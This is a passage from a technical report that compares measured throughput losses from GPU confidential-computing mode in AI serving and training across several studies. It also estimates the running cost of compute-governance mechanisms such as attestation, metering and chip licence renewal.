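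Zhu and colleagues had measured a loss of only 9% with a model of the same size on the same type of GPU. Schambach and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 8 bits and used a faster serving program, so each token probably took less time and a fixed delay made up a larger share of that time. The TensorRT-LLM release they used dates from early 2025 and presumably lacks the changes Nvidia later made for CC mode.

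### Results on Blackwell in 2026

NVIDIA tested a B300 server running the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. It used SGLang with two patches for CC mode, and compared performance with CC mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. The tests covered 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,024-token answer. CC mode reduced performance by 2.0 to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0 to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts.

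CC mode reduced performance by 3.9% on average, and only 2 of the 14 combinations reached the 98% of normal performance claimed in Nvidia's headline. The loss might be larger for customers who normally use SGLang's "symmetric memory" option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs, because Nvidia ran its baseline without it. Nvidia lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it, and it does not say how many times it repeated each test.

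Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested more configurations than anyone else. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (6 billion of 229 billion). They ran it on B200s in a patched version of SGLang, with 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. It lost 1.5% on four GPUs, and 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another on eight. Each figure compares the medians of five runs in each mode, so these are the best-supported numbers for Blackwell.

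The losses were much larger with the standard release of SGLang. An 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost 34 to 39% when serving 16 to 64 requests at a time. Asad and Grunseid say that the patches reduce the loss on "the same single-GPU workload" to below 1%, but the patched result comes from a 72-billion-parameter model. A larger model spends more time on arithmetic in each step, which would hide some of the delay even without the patches. Their measurements of the time per token are better evidence for the patches, because CC mode returned to normal speed in them. The patched 72-billion-parameter model also exceeded 1% in some tests, with a median loss of 1.2% and a maximum of 6.5% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

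Even with patched software, serving slowed more when answers were short. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 slowed by 14.4% with 256-token answers, 10.1% with 512, 7.0% with 1,024 and 1.1% with 2,048. During prefill, the GPUs must exchange partial results for the whole prompt over encrypted NVLink, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, used vLLM on a single B300 and did not adapt the software for their main comparison. Two models that use all their weights for every token lost 13% and 14%, and two mixture-of-experts models lost 25% and 28%. A model with 120 billion parameters lost only 1.1%, but it received 1.19 requests per second. A server with that much spare time can slow down and still finish nearly all its work, so this test is weak evidence of how many extra GPUs a busy service would need.

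Yin and Wang's headline range of 13 to 27% leaves out their worst results. DeepSeek V4 Flash took 1.56 to 1.69 times as long in CC mode, a 36 to 41% loss of speed. GLM-4.7-Flash with speculative decoding took up to 2.42 times as long, a 59% loss.

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs all its customers' models in CC mode. They measured how much CC mode lengthened the wait between tokens on B300s. The increase was as little as 1% with versions of TensorRT-LLM and SGLang that Nvidia had adapted to CC mode. With vLLM, which nobody had adapted, it was about 30% when the GPUs were busy. In the worst case, a single short request to Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, the wait grew by 118% and decode throughput fell by about half.

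### Why the results disagree

Software makes the largest difference to the slowdown. Every Blackwell loss below 8% in these studies comes from patched software, a setup that avoids the overlapping copies that CC mode blocks, or a server running below capacity. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1.7 to 2.8% on a standard release of SGLang, using a 120-billion-parameter model whose design rules out overlapping copies. In mid-2026 the main serving programs did not yet include the patches as standard, so a company that installed one of them and turned on CC mode without further changes would have seen the higher losses.

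Larger batches help unadapted software because more requests share the fixed delay in each step. Consistent with this, Verma and Drean found that the wait between tokens for Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs increased by 118% with one request but by 49% with 32, although the 32-request test also used longer prompts. Batching does not help with every kind of delay. On standard SGLang, the loss Asad and Grunseid measured rose slightly as they added requests, because each step still had to wait for a blocked copy.

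With patched software, larger batches can increase the loss instead of reducing it. Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU server had no measurable loss with one to eight requests, but lost 3.4% with 16 and 5.4% with 64 or 128. The patches had removed most of the fixed delay, and the remaining loss came from NVLink traffic, which takes up more of each step as the batch grows. Nvidia's losses with short prompts also rose, from 2.0% with 4 requests to 7.5% with 128, but fell to 4.6% with 256.

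The effect of prompt length depends on how the model is split across GPUs. On a single B300, where there is no traffic between GPUs, Verma and Drean found that vLLM lost 22% with 128-token prompts and answers, and 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers. Asad and Grunseid found that the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts when they used tensor parallelism for the attention layers. With a different model and no tensor parallelism in those layers, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Both of their tests used 256-token answers, and the losses would be smaller in a service that generates longer ones.

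Splitting a model across more GPUs usually increases the performance loss. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal performance on four B300s and 46% on eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. Asad and Grunseid's patched server lost about half as much on four GPUs as on eight, and the four-GPU version still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. An operator could therefore avoid part of the loss by running two four-GPU copies of a model instead of one eight-GPU copy, if the model fits on four GPUs.

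The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. Yin and Wang's simplest fix for vLLM was to stop it from overlapping copies with other work. With this fix, a 27-billion-parameter model produced 4,104 tokens per second in CC mode. Without CC mode, it produced 4,153 with the overlap off and 4,522 with it on, so the loss is 1% against the first baseline and 9% against the second. An owner who did not need CC mode would leave the overlap on, so 9% is the better estimate of the slowdown from using CC mode. The same comparison gives a 19% loss for one of the mixture-of-experts models.

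The table puts the main results for steady serving into one unit. "Adapted" means that the software included changes for CC mode.

| Study | GPUs | Serving software | Workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 H100 or H200 | vLLM | 8 to 70 billion parameters, one request | 0–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | vLLM | 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Not named | 7 and 30 billion parameters, overloaded server | 15–17% |
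| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | TensorRT-LLM, early 2025 | 8 billion parameters, short texts | About 26–39% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | TensorRT-LLM or SGLang, adapted | Best case | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | SGLang, adapted | 72 billion parameters | 0–7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | SGLang, adapted | 229 billion parameters, 2,048-token answers | 1.5–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | SGLang, adapted | 397 billion parameters, 1,024-token answers | 1.0–7.5% |
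| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | SGLang, adapted | 229 billion parameters, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | vLLM, overlap off | 27 billion parameters | 9% |
| Verma and Drean | 1 B300 | vLLM | 31 billion parameters, eight requests | 11–22% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | vLLM | 26 to 35 billion parameters | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | SGLang, standard release | 8 billion parameters | 34–39% |
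| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | vLLM | Kimi K2.6, 1 to 32 requests | 30–48% |

Once converted to the same units, the Blackwell results mostly agree. Throughput usually falls by 1 to 8% with software adapted for CC mode, and by 10 to 40% without it. The loss is greater for adapted software when answers are short, and for unadapted software when a model on many GPUs serves very few users. If a rule required CC mode, large AI developers' losses would probably be in the lower range, since they have engineers who can adapt their serving software. Smaller operators would depend on the makers of vLLM and SGLang to do it. An operator that lost 39% of its throughput would need 64% more GPUs to make up for it.

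### How far to trust the figures

Every Blackwell result comes from a company that gains from reporting low losses. Phala advertises "up to 99% efficiency" on Hopper in its product documentation, which matches Zhu and colleagues' result for a 70-billion-parameter model but not their results for smaller models. These companies can also benefit from reporting high losses on unadapted software, because Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil have all worked on fixes, and a fix looks more valuable when the original losses are high. The range for unadapted software is still believable, because three companies found large losses using different models and two different serving programs.

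The university-led Hopper studies by Chrapek, Martínez Ibarra and their colleagues have less obvious conflicts of interest, but neither tested Blackwell. Schambach and colleagues include staff of Scontain, and their paper is about Scontain's security software. That software added no measurable delay of its own, and the losses reported here come from comparing ordinary CC mode with a normal server.

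Differences of a percentage point or two between studies mean little, because few of the results rest on repeated tests. Yin and Wang's B300 figures are single runs from a limited period of access to the machine. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once per mode. Most of Asad and Grunseid's figures also come from single runs, which they say can vary by about two percentage points. One of their settings on eight GPUs gave a loss of 4.8% in one test and 1.1% in another, against about 3% in the repeated runs.

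Larger errors are also possible. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they restarted the system before each measurement. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13%, 21% and 26% for a 27-billion-parameter model in three tests of standard vLLM. They attribute part of the difference to one test including the start-up period while another measured only steady running.

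### Costs outside steady serving

Loading a model takes longer in CC mode, but the best-known figure exaggerates the effect. Yin and Wang's "34x model-load slowdown" compares a standard loader with their own, both with CC mode on. At the speed they measured, a B300 in CC mode can copy the model's roughly 63 gigabytes in under six seconds. Most of the standard loader's 287 seconds therefore came from the way it prepared and transferred the data. Using eight threads cut the time to 57 seconds, and an existing open-source loader cut it to 36. Yin and Wang published no times for these loaders with CC mode off, so their test cannot show how much of the delay CC mode caused.

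Even the slowest of these load times matters little for a server that keeps one model loaded. A 287-second load once a day takes up 0.3% of the day. Loading becomes a serious delay when a service switches models often, as in the experiment by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, or must start extra servers quickly to meet a surge in demand.

The loss is greater when a model does not fit in GPU memory and the server must keep fetching parts of it from the CPU. In one experiment in *PipeLLM* (2024), a 66-billion-parameter model needed 132 GB of memory but ran on an H100 with only 80 GB. CC mode reduced its throughput by up to 88.2%, a loss that would take more than eight times as many GPUs to offset. The same model would fit on one B200 or B300, so operators with newer GPUs can more easily avoid this problem.

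A model's KV cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already read, so that it does not have to process the text again. When GPU memory fills up, the server can move part of this cache to CPU memory and restore it when a user returns. Yin and Wang tested this with a small model on a B300, restoring about 1.1 gigabytes per request. CC mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. In the same test on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, the wait increased by 43%.

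Almost all of the delay from restoring the cache was avoidable. After Yin and Wang stopped vLLM from overlapping copies, the wait for the first token on the B300 fell to 413 milliseconds, about 2% above normal. On the RTX Pro 6000, they also set the server to save only cache blocks it had used at least twice. This reduced the data sent to the CPU from 2.3 gigabytes to 2.3 megabytes, and the wait fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

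The slowdown is harder to fix with speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses together. This adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. On a single Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean found that CC mode lengthened the wait between tokens by 21 to 26% without speculative decoding and by about 70% with it. On those figures, speculative decoding would make a server in CC mode faster only if it normally sped up decoding by a factor of more than about 1.4.

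Some large services run prefill and decode on separate groups of servers and send the KV cache between them over the network. In CC mode, this data has to go through the CPU on both sides, which Asad and Grunseid expect to make such services harder to run. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which traffic between confidential GPU servers reached 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. None of the benchmarks in the table covers a model spread over several servers, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the largest services.

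Attestation adds very little overhead. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds, across 100 attempts, to attest a confidential virtual machine and its H200 GPU. Attestation would take somewhat longer in practice, because they ran the verifying software on the same machine to avoid network delays and skipped some checks that the software did not yet support. Even several seconds at start-up would not affect a server's throughput.

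CC mode also makes the software harder to improve. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs but can no longer trace GPU activity. Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode to see the timing of individual commands, and this slowed the GPU enough that they took their throughput figures from separate runs. Developers can tune most of their code with CC mode off, but they must turn it on to study the delays it causes. Nobody has estimated how much engineering time this adds.

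## Measured slowdowns when training models

Training loses more throughput in CC mode than well-configured serving does. In tests on single servers with eight GPUs, training lost 10 to 32% of its throughput, compared with 1 to 8% for most serving on adapted software. None of these training tests used more than one server, although developers train frontier models on thousands.

### Why training depends on the links between GPUs

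When a server generates text, only a few kilobytes per token cross between CPU and GPU. Training moves far more data, most of it between GPUs. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The backward pass gives each GPU its own gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The GPUs average these gradients in an all-reduce before updating the weights, so that their copies of the model stay identical. Training GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, this way means exchanging about 6 gigabytes of gradients at every step.

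Larger models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several. Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange activations, the intermediate results of each layer, during the forward and backward passes. Expert parallelism puts parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token's data to the parts that will process it. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a slice of the weights and collects the other slices when it needs them. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

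The link between CPU and GPU matters less in training, but it still adds some delay. Each step starts with the CPU sending the GPU a batch of input data, which is small for text and larger for images. The CPU also launches the kernels, and Verma and Drean put the number of launches at hundreds to thousands per step.

### The 2025 study of data-parallel training

Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported the largest published slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). They trained two image classifiers, two versions of the text model BERT and two sizes of GPT-2. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average with the security features on, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

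| GPUs | Model and setting | Step time, relative to normal | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Six models, default message size | 1.97 to 16.78 | 49–94% |
| 4 | Average of six models, default message size | 8.68 | 88% |
| 4 | GPT-2-XL, default message size | 41.6 | 98% |
| 8 | Average of six models, default message size | 16 | 94% |
| 8 | GPT-2-XL, default message size | 81.8 | 99% |
| 2 | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 1.62 | 38% |
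| 4 | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 3.03 | 67% |
| 2 | GPT-2-XL, fully sharded | 1.21 | 17% |

The slowdown grows with the number of GPUs because of the way they add up their gradients. In a ring all-reduce, *n* GPUs form a ring, and each one passes a chunk of data to its neighbour. After *n* − 1 rounds, each GPU holds the complete sum for one chunk, and another *n* − 1 rounds distribute these sums to all the GPUs. In every round, each GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the chunk it receives. If a training step contains *k* all-reduces, Lee and colleagues count

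encryption and decryption operations per step = 4*k*(*n* − 1).

On four GPUs, that makes 60 operations for a small image model with 5 all-reduces per step, and 1,704 for GPT-2-XL with 142.

GPT-2-XL needs so many all-reduces because PyTorch, the training software, groups gradients into buckets and sends each one as soon as it is full, while the GPU is still computing the rest of the backward pass. Without encryption, this overlap keeps the exchanges to at most 2.6% of a GPT-2-XL step. Encryption adds a delay to every bucket. GPT-2-XL was also an unfavourable test case because memory limits allowed only one training example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the exchanges.

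Larger buckets removed most of the slowdown. When Lee and colleagues raised the bucket size, the amount of data sent in each transfer, from 44 to 430 megabytes, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as much encryption work, but total encryption work fell by 90% because there were far fewer transfers. Doubling the bucket size from 430 megabytes was counterproductive because it eliminated only one more transfer and made each one much slower to encrypt.

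Some of these figures are inconsistent. On four GPUs, all six models slowed by a factor of at least 3.29 and one slowed by 41.6, so the arithmetic mean must be at least 9.7. The reported average of 8.68 is presumably a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. Lee and colleagues also report that larger buckets cut the four-GPU step time by a factor of 7.31. That would reduce the 41.6 slowdown to 5.7, almost twice the 3.03 they give.

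### Why these figures do not apply to Nvidia's current systems

A more serious problem is that Lee and colleagues did not test Nvidia's own encryption between GPUs. Nvidia had not released drivers that let several GPUs share one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary computing cores. Verma and Drean describe the study as using "emulated drivers", though "emulated encryption" would be more exact.

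Lee and colleagues checked their programs against real CC mode on one H100. Training times were within 16% and 13% of those in real CC mode for the two image models, and differed by an average of 1.3% for the language models. Because a single GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with, the check covered the link to the CPU but not the link between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the reported slowdown.

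No Nvidia system works the way the emulation did. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, Nvidia left NVLink encryption out of its Protected PCIe mode to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts NVLink with dedicated circuits. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at or near the speed of the link.

Blackwell's fixed delay in CC mode is 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange, so GPT-2-XL's 142 exchanges would add about 2 milliseconds to each step. Without encryption, the models in Lee and colleagues' two-GPU tests took 200 to 800 milliseconds per step. On those numbers, the fixed delay would add about 1% at most to step time, and the slightly lower bandwidth would add a similar amount.

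The study is still useful for a stricter security standard. Protected PCIe assumes that nobody will tap the NVLink connections, an assumption Lee and colleagues did not want to make. If a treaty inspector did not trust those connections on Hopper servers already in use, encryption would have to run in software, and losses like those in the table would become relevant. The advice to send fewer, larger messages probably holds on any system with a fixed delay per exchange.

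### Eight-GPU results from 2026

Tests on real multi-GPU Blackwell systems had to wait for driver support. In August 2025, NVIDIA's driver still limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential virtual machine, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with a newer driver. Two companies published training results in June 2026.

Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s with Megatron, Nvidia's software for large training runs. The first had 41 billion parameters and was dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token. They split it with tensor parallelism and trained it once with 16-bit numbers and once with 8-bit. The second was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, split with expert parallelism.

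Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones called an adapter. The table converts both studies to the same units.

| Study | GPUs | Training job | Step time, relative to normal | Throughput loss |
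|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters | 1.11 | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1.13 | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 1.24 | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22 | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27 | 21% |
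| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 | 32% |

Asad and Grunseid summarize their training result as a 10 to 13% performance loss, which leaves out the 8-bit test. Developers use 8-bit numbers to speed up training, but in this test the 8-bit steps were 4% longer than the 16-bit steps with CC mode off, and 14% longer with it on. Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger loss in 8-bit to exchanges taking up more of a shorter step, but the 8-bit steps were longer. Anyone with this setup would train in 16-bit. If a better-tuned 8-bit run did shorten the arithmetic, exchanges would take up a larger share of the step and the loss could exceed 12%.

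CC mode also affects energy use in training, but the evidence is thin. Asad and Grunseid report that each GPU drew 960 watts in the 16-bit test with CC mode off and less with it on, but they don't say how much less. Each step took 13% longer with CC mode on, so it used more energy unless the draw fell to about 850 watts or lower.

### What causes the loss

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but their own measurements suggest that lower bandwidth explains only part of it. In their test on four B200s, CC mode made an all-reduce take about 19% longer. If exchanges slowed by that much during training, they would have to fill about 70% of a training step, without overlapping with arithmetic, to make the step 13% longer. To explain the 8-bit result, they would have to fill more than the entire step. Exchanges among eight GPUs may slow down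 more than exchanges among four, and the loss of arithmetic in the NVLink switch may slow training more than it slowed the all-reduce test. Slower kernel launches probably contribute too.

The Hopper results support the same conclusion. NVLink encryption cannot have caused any of Gemma's slowdown on the H200s, because Hopper does not use it. Verma and Drean attribute the slowdown to delays around each training step: launching kernels, moving data between CPU and GPU, using encrypted CPU memory and coordinating the GPUs.

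This explanation also accounts for LoRA's higher losses. Full fine-tuning does roughly three units of arithmetic per step, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA skips most of the gradient calculations for the frozen weights, which saves about one unit. If CC mode added the same delay to both kinds of step, Llama's 21% loss in full fine-tuning would become about 29% with LoRA, close to the measured 30%. The same calculation for Gemma gives 25%, well short of the measured 32%, so something else must have differed between those two jobs. LoRA also exchanges far fewer gradients, so gradient traffic is unlikely to be the main cause.

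It is harder to say why Asad and Grunseid found smaller losses than Verma and Drean, but software is a more likely reason than step length. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, which combines many small operations into larger kernels, while Verma and Drean used a general-purpose fine-tuning package that probably launches more kernels for the same arithmetic. Step length does not explain the difference, because Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model had the smallest loss with steps of only 2.16 seconds, compared with almost 14 seconds for their dense model. The two studies also used different models and split them differently. Verma and Drean ran each job once per mode and took the median over roughly 80 to 100 steps, so a gap of two or three percentage points between their results means little.

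The 10 to 12% loss is the better guide to pretraining on one server, because developers who train large models use software closer to Megatron. Asad and Grunseid's claim that this loss is a hardware floor that software cannot lower seems premature, because neither company tested training software adapted to CC mode, and patches removed most of the loss in their own serving tests. Ordinary software faults can also cause slowdowns. According to NVIDIA's release notes, one version of its communication library slowed applications on eight-GPU Hopper servers by up to 10%, which a later version fixed.

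### Training across many servers

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). That is over 12,500 times as many GPUs as in the largest confidential training test. Results from one server do not extrapolate directly to a cluster, because GPUs in different servers communicate over the data-centre network, and CC mode handles that traffic much less efficiently than NVLink traffic.

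GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with CC mode, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on their B200 server in 2026. Without it, data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. Both trips between CPU and GPU use the bounce buffer, at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond eight GPUs. Neither study measured the effect.

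A rough calculation shows how uncertain the loss is. At two bytes per gradient, a 41-billion-parameter model has about 82 gigabytes of gradients. In a data-parallel run over many servers, each server has to send and receive about 164 gigabytes per step, twice that amount. If software sent all of it through one GPU's encrypted path, at 10 gigabytes per second, the exchange would take about 16 seconds. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took about 14 seconds per step on one server with CC mode off, so even if the exchange overlapped with arithmetic, it would lengthen the step. With no overlap, the step would take more than twice as long.

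If all eight GPUs could use their own encrypted paths at full speed, together they could move the same data between GPU and CPU in about 2 seconds, and the detour might then add little time. It is not yet known whether software can keep all eight paths busy while also encrypting network traffic. TDISP would remove the detour, but only on systems where both the GPU and the network card support it.

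Long runs may also need interruptions. The cipher that protects data between CPU and GPU needs a unique number for each message, and NVIDIA warns in its release notes that an application on an eight-GPU Hopper server will crash if these numbers run out. This setup cannot change its encryption keys during a run, so the user has to restart the virtual machine. NVIDIA does not say how long the numbers last. On a large cluster, the GPUs would do no useful work during each restart while the model reloaded from its last saved state. The measurements in the table would not include this lost time, because they cover only steady training.

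### Rack-scale systems

Newer systems connect more GPUs by NVLink, which reduces network traffic. VentureBeat reports that the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link in its rack. Oracle's cloud has offered it to all customers since October 2026, but NVIDIA gives no training measurements for it in CC mode.

Results on Rubin could be better or worse. The links between its CPUs and GPUs no longer use PCIe, which could shorten the delays that Verma and Drean describe. According to VentureBeat, each Rubin GPU has twice the NVLink bandwidth and 2.5 times the arithmetic speed for inference of a GPU in the previous Blackwell rack. Faster arithmetic makes any fixed delay a larger share of a training step. Nvidia includes the rack's interconnects in the protected area, but has not said whether the NVLink switches can again add up partial results in CC mode.

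Nvidia is also selling confidential computing directly to frontier developers. It introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, which lets a developer run protected work on a rented server without a virtual machine. Sina's Chinese-language report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) says that Nvidia extended support at the same time to its Grace Blackwell racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers, and that Google's cloud will offer it on Blackwell racks. The report gives no performance figures. Even with 72 GPUs per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 racks, and the traffic between them would still depend on the network.

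### Why the gap matters for agreements on large training runs

Agreements that limit training would apply to runs far larger than any of these tests. In Asad and Grunseid's 16-bit test with CC mode off, each B200 performed 627 trillion operations per second. At that rate, eight B200s would need 63 years to reach, for example, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Finishing in 100 days would take about 1,850 GPUs, or some 230 servers. Practically every run above the threshold therefore has to send traffic between servers, which nobody has measured in CC mode.

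The gap matters most for attested workload reports, since location checks and licences do not need encrypted exchanges between GPUs. If those reports required CC mode on every server, a government could not tell from existing evidence whether developers would lose 10% of their throughput or several times that. On a 100,000-GPU cluster, making up for a 30% loss would take about 32,000 more GPUs than making up for a 10% loss.

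A large slowdown could also change how developers train. CC mode would slow methods that exchange data at every step more than those that exchange it rarely. Methods that exchange data rarely also make it easier to split a run among several smaller sites, where an inspector would have more trouble finding it. A rule requiring CC mode could therefore encourage training that is harder to monitor.

A cloud company could fill this gap with existing technology by running the same training job on 8, 64 and 512 GPUs, with CC mode off and then on, and publishing the step times. The results would show whether the slowdown levels off or keeps growing as a run spreads over more servers, which matters more for an agreement than another precise figure for a single server.

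## The running cost of metering, licensing and workload checks

CC mode slows a server because it hides data from whoever operates the machine. Many governance mechanisms do not need this secrecy. A developer under a compute limit already owns the model and the data, and an inspector only needs evidence that the developer cannot forge. A short signed message can carry a counter reading or a licence, while the model's data travels unencrypted at full speed.

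Other mechanisms need more than CC mode provides. CC mode attests to the software present at start-up but doesn't record what that software does afterwards. It can also obstruct checks, because Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in CC mode. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that CC mode also stops outside devices from reading GPU memory.

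The table lists the main functions in rough order of expected burden.

| Function | Work added | How often | Evidence on running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed report | At start-up | Measured at about a second |
| Metering | Reading counters and passing on totals | Regularly, or with each message | Estimates of log size |
| Licensing | Random numbers out, signed licences back | Perhaps twice a day | Estimates of message size |
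| Logging and hashing | Fingerprints and copies of data | Throughout the job | Measured for fine-tuning, estimated for serving |
| Re-running samples | Repeating part of the work | Usually after the job | Measured for fine-tuning |
| Guarantee processor | Inspecting or encrypting all traffic | On every transfer | Rough estimates of the arithmetic |

### Attestation and counters

Start-up attestation took just over a second in the test by Schambach and colleagues, but it does not cover code that the developer loads later. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme from the company EQTY Lab that also covers this later code. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the initial software, and a session key then signs all the data and code that follow. This should add little overhead if the data arrives in large files. However, people have to do much of the work, because the auditor must go through detailed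 logs of all that software and data.

Metering a single chip is simple because an H100 already counts its own operations, but a cluster is harder because each GPU builds on results from many others. In Petrie and Aarne's design, every accelerator keeps a list of the accelerators whose work could have influenced its data, with a FLOP total for each. It attaches this list to everything it sends, and the receiver keeps the higher total for each entry to avoid counting the same work twice. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list of a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

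That is true only of large transfers. With 100,000 accelerators the list is 2.8 megabytes, and a network card running at 100 gigabytes per second would take 28 microseconds to send it. At that speed, a message of a few kilobytes takes less than a tenth of a microsecond. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting some accelerators summarise the totals for a group. Sending only the changed entries would presumably help too.

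The same design can delay incoming data. A developer could split a large run into smaller ones and feed the results of each into the next as ordinary input. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose having auditors vet outside data, or delaying it. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hamper runs that work in parallel, but runs in sequence might require a delay of three months. Small amounts of data could enter freely, so chatbot users need not notice. A developer who wanted to train on new data would have to pay for an audit or wait, and neither would show up as lost throughput.

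A meter can be outside the chip, and a sensor on the power supply gives the GPU no extra work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current a GPU draws can reveal hidden training. It reports that a classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen before. Someone would still have to investigate the false alarms. The paper also considers a harder case, in which an operator trains a model using the spare capacity left by declared inference.

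### Licence renewal

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip with thousands of security blocks would renew its licences. Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip sends to an authoriser, and the authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

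Each random number is 128 bits long, or 16 bytes. If a chip has 10,000 blocks, one renewal sends out

10,000 × 16 bytes = 160 kB.

Petrie's figure of about 10 kB for the data a chip sends implies 625 blocks, at 16 bytes per block. The paper's estimate of chip area uses 10,000 blocks. A footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but the total in that footnote fits 10,000. A chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB, which Petrie may have rounded down to 10 kB.

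The difference hardly matters for speed. At the footnote's two renewals a day, 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would send 32 gigabytes a day, an average of 0.4 megabytes per second for the whole data centre. It matters more for secrecy, because encrypted data looks like random numbers. Petrie expects the outgoing data to raise concern, especially at data centres with no outside connection. A thief who replaced every random number with stolen data could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a month at 32 gigabytes a day, or in 500 days at 10 kB per renewal. Both times are minimums, since a block whose number the thief had replaced would not get a valid licence.

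The authoriser would do far more work than the chips. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, two renewals a day would require 20 billion signatures, or about 230,000 per second. Petrie wants the signing keys kept in certified secure hardware and suggests that several independent parties might have to approve their use, which would add to the work. Using one signature per chip would cut the number of signatures 10,000-fold, but every block would then need a way to confirm that the signature covered its own number.

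Petrie would place the blocks where the chip's circuits have time to spare, to avoid slowing its clock. The design exists only on paper, so the absence of a slowdown is a prediction. Restarts would add some delay, because the allowance returns to zero and the chip cannot work until new licences arrive.

Licence length is a compromise. Petrie and Aarne note that the holder of a three-month licence could ignore a rule change for three months, while frequent renewals burden operators. They suggest one-way links that let licences into a data centre and nothing out. Such links would not work with blocks that must send out random numbers. They might work with a variant Petrie also describes, in which each block numbers its licences in order, because the authoriser could predict the next number.

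### Logging and hashing

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the hash. An inspector who has kept only the hashes can later check whether a developer has altered the records.

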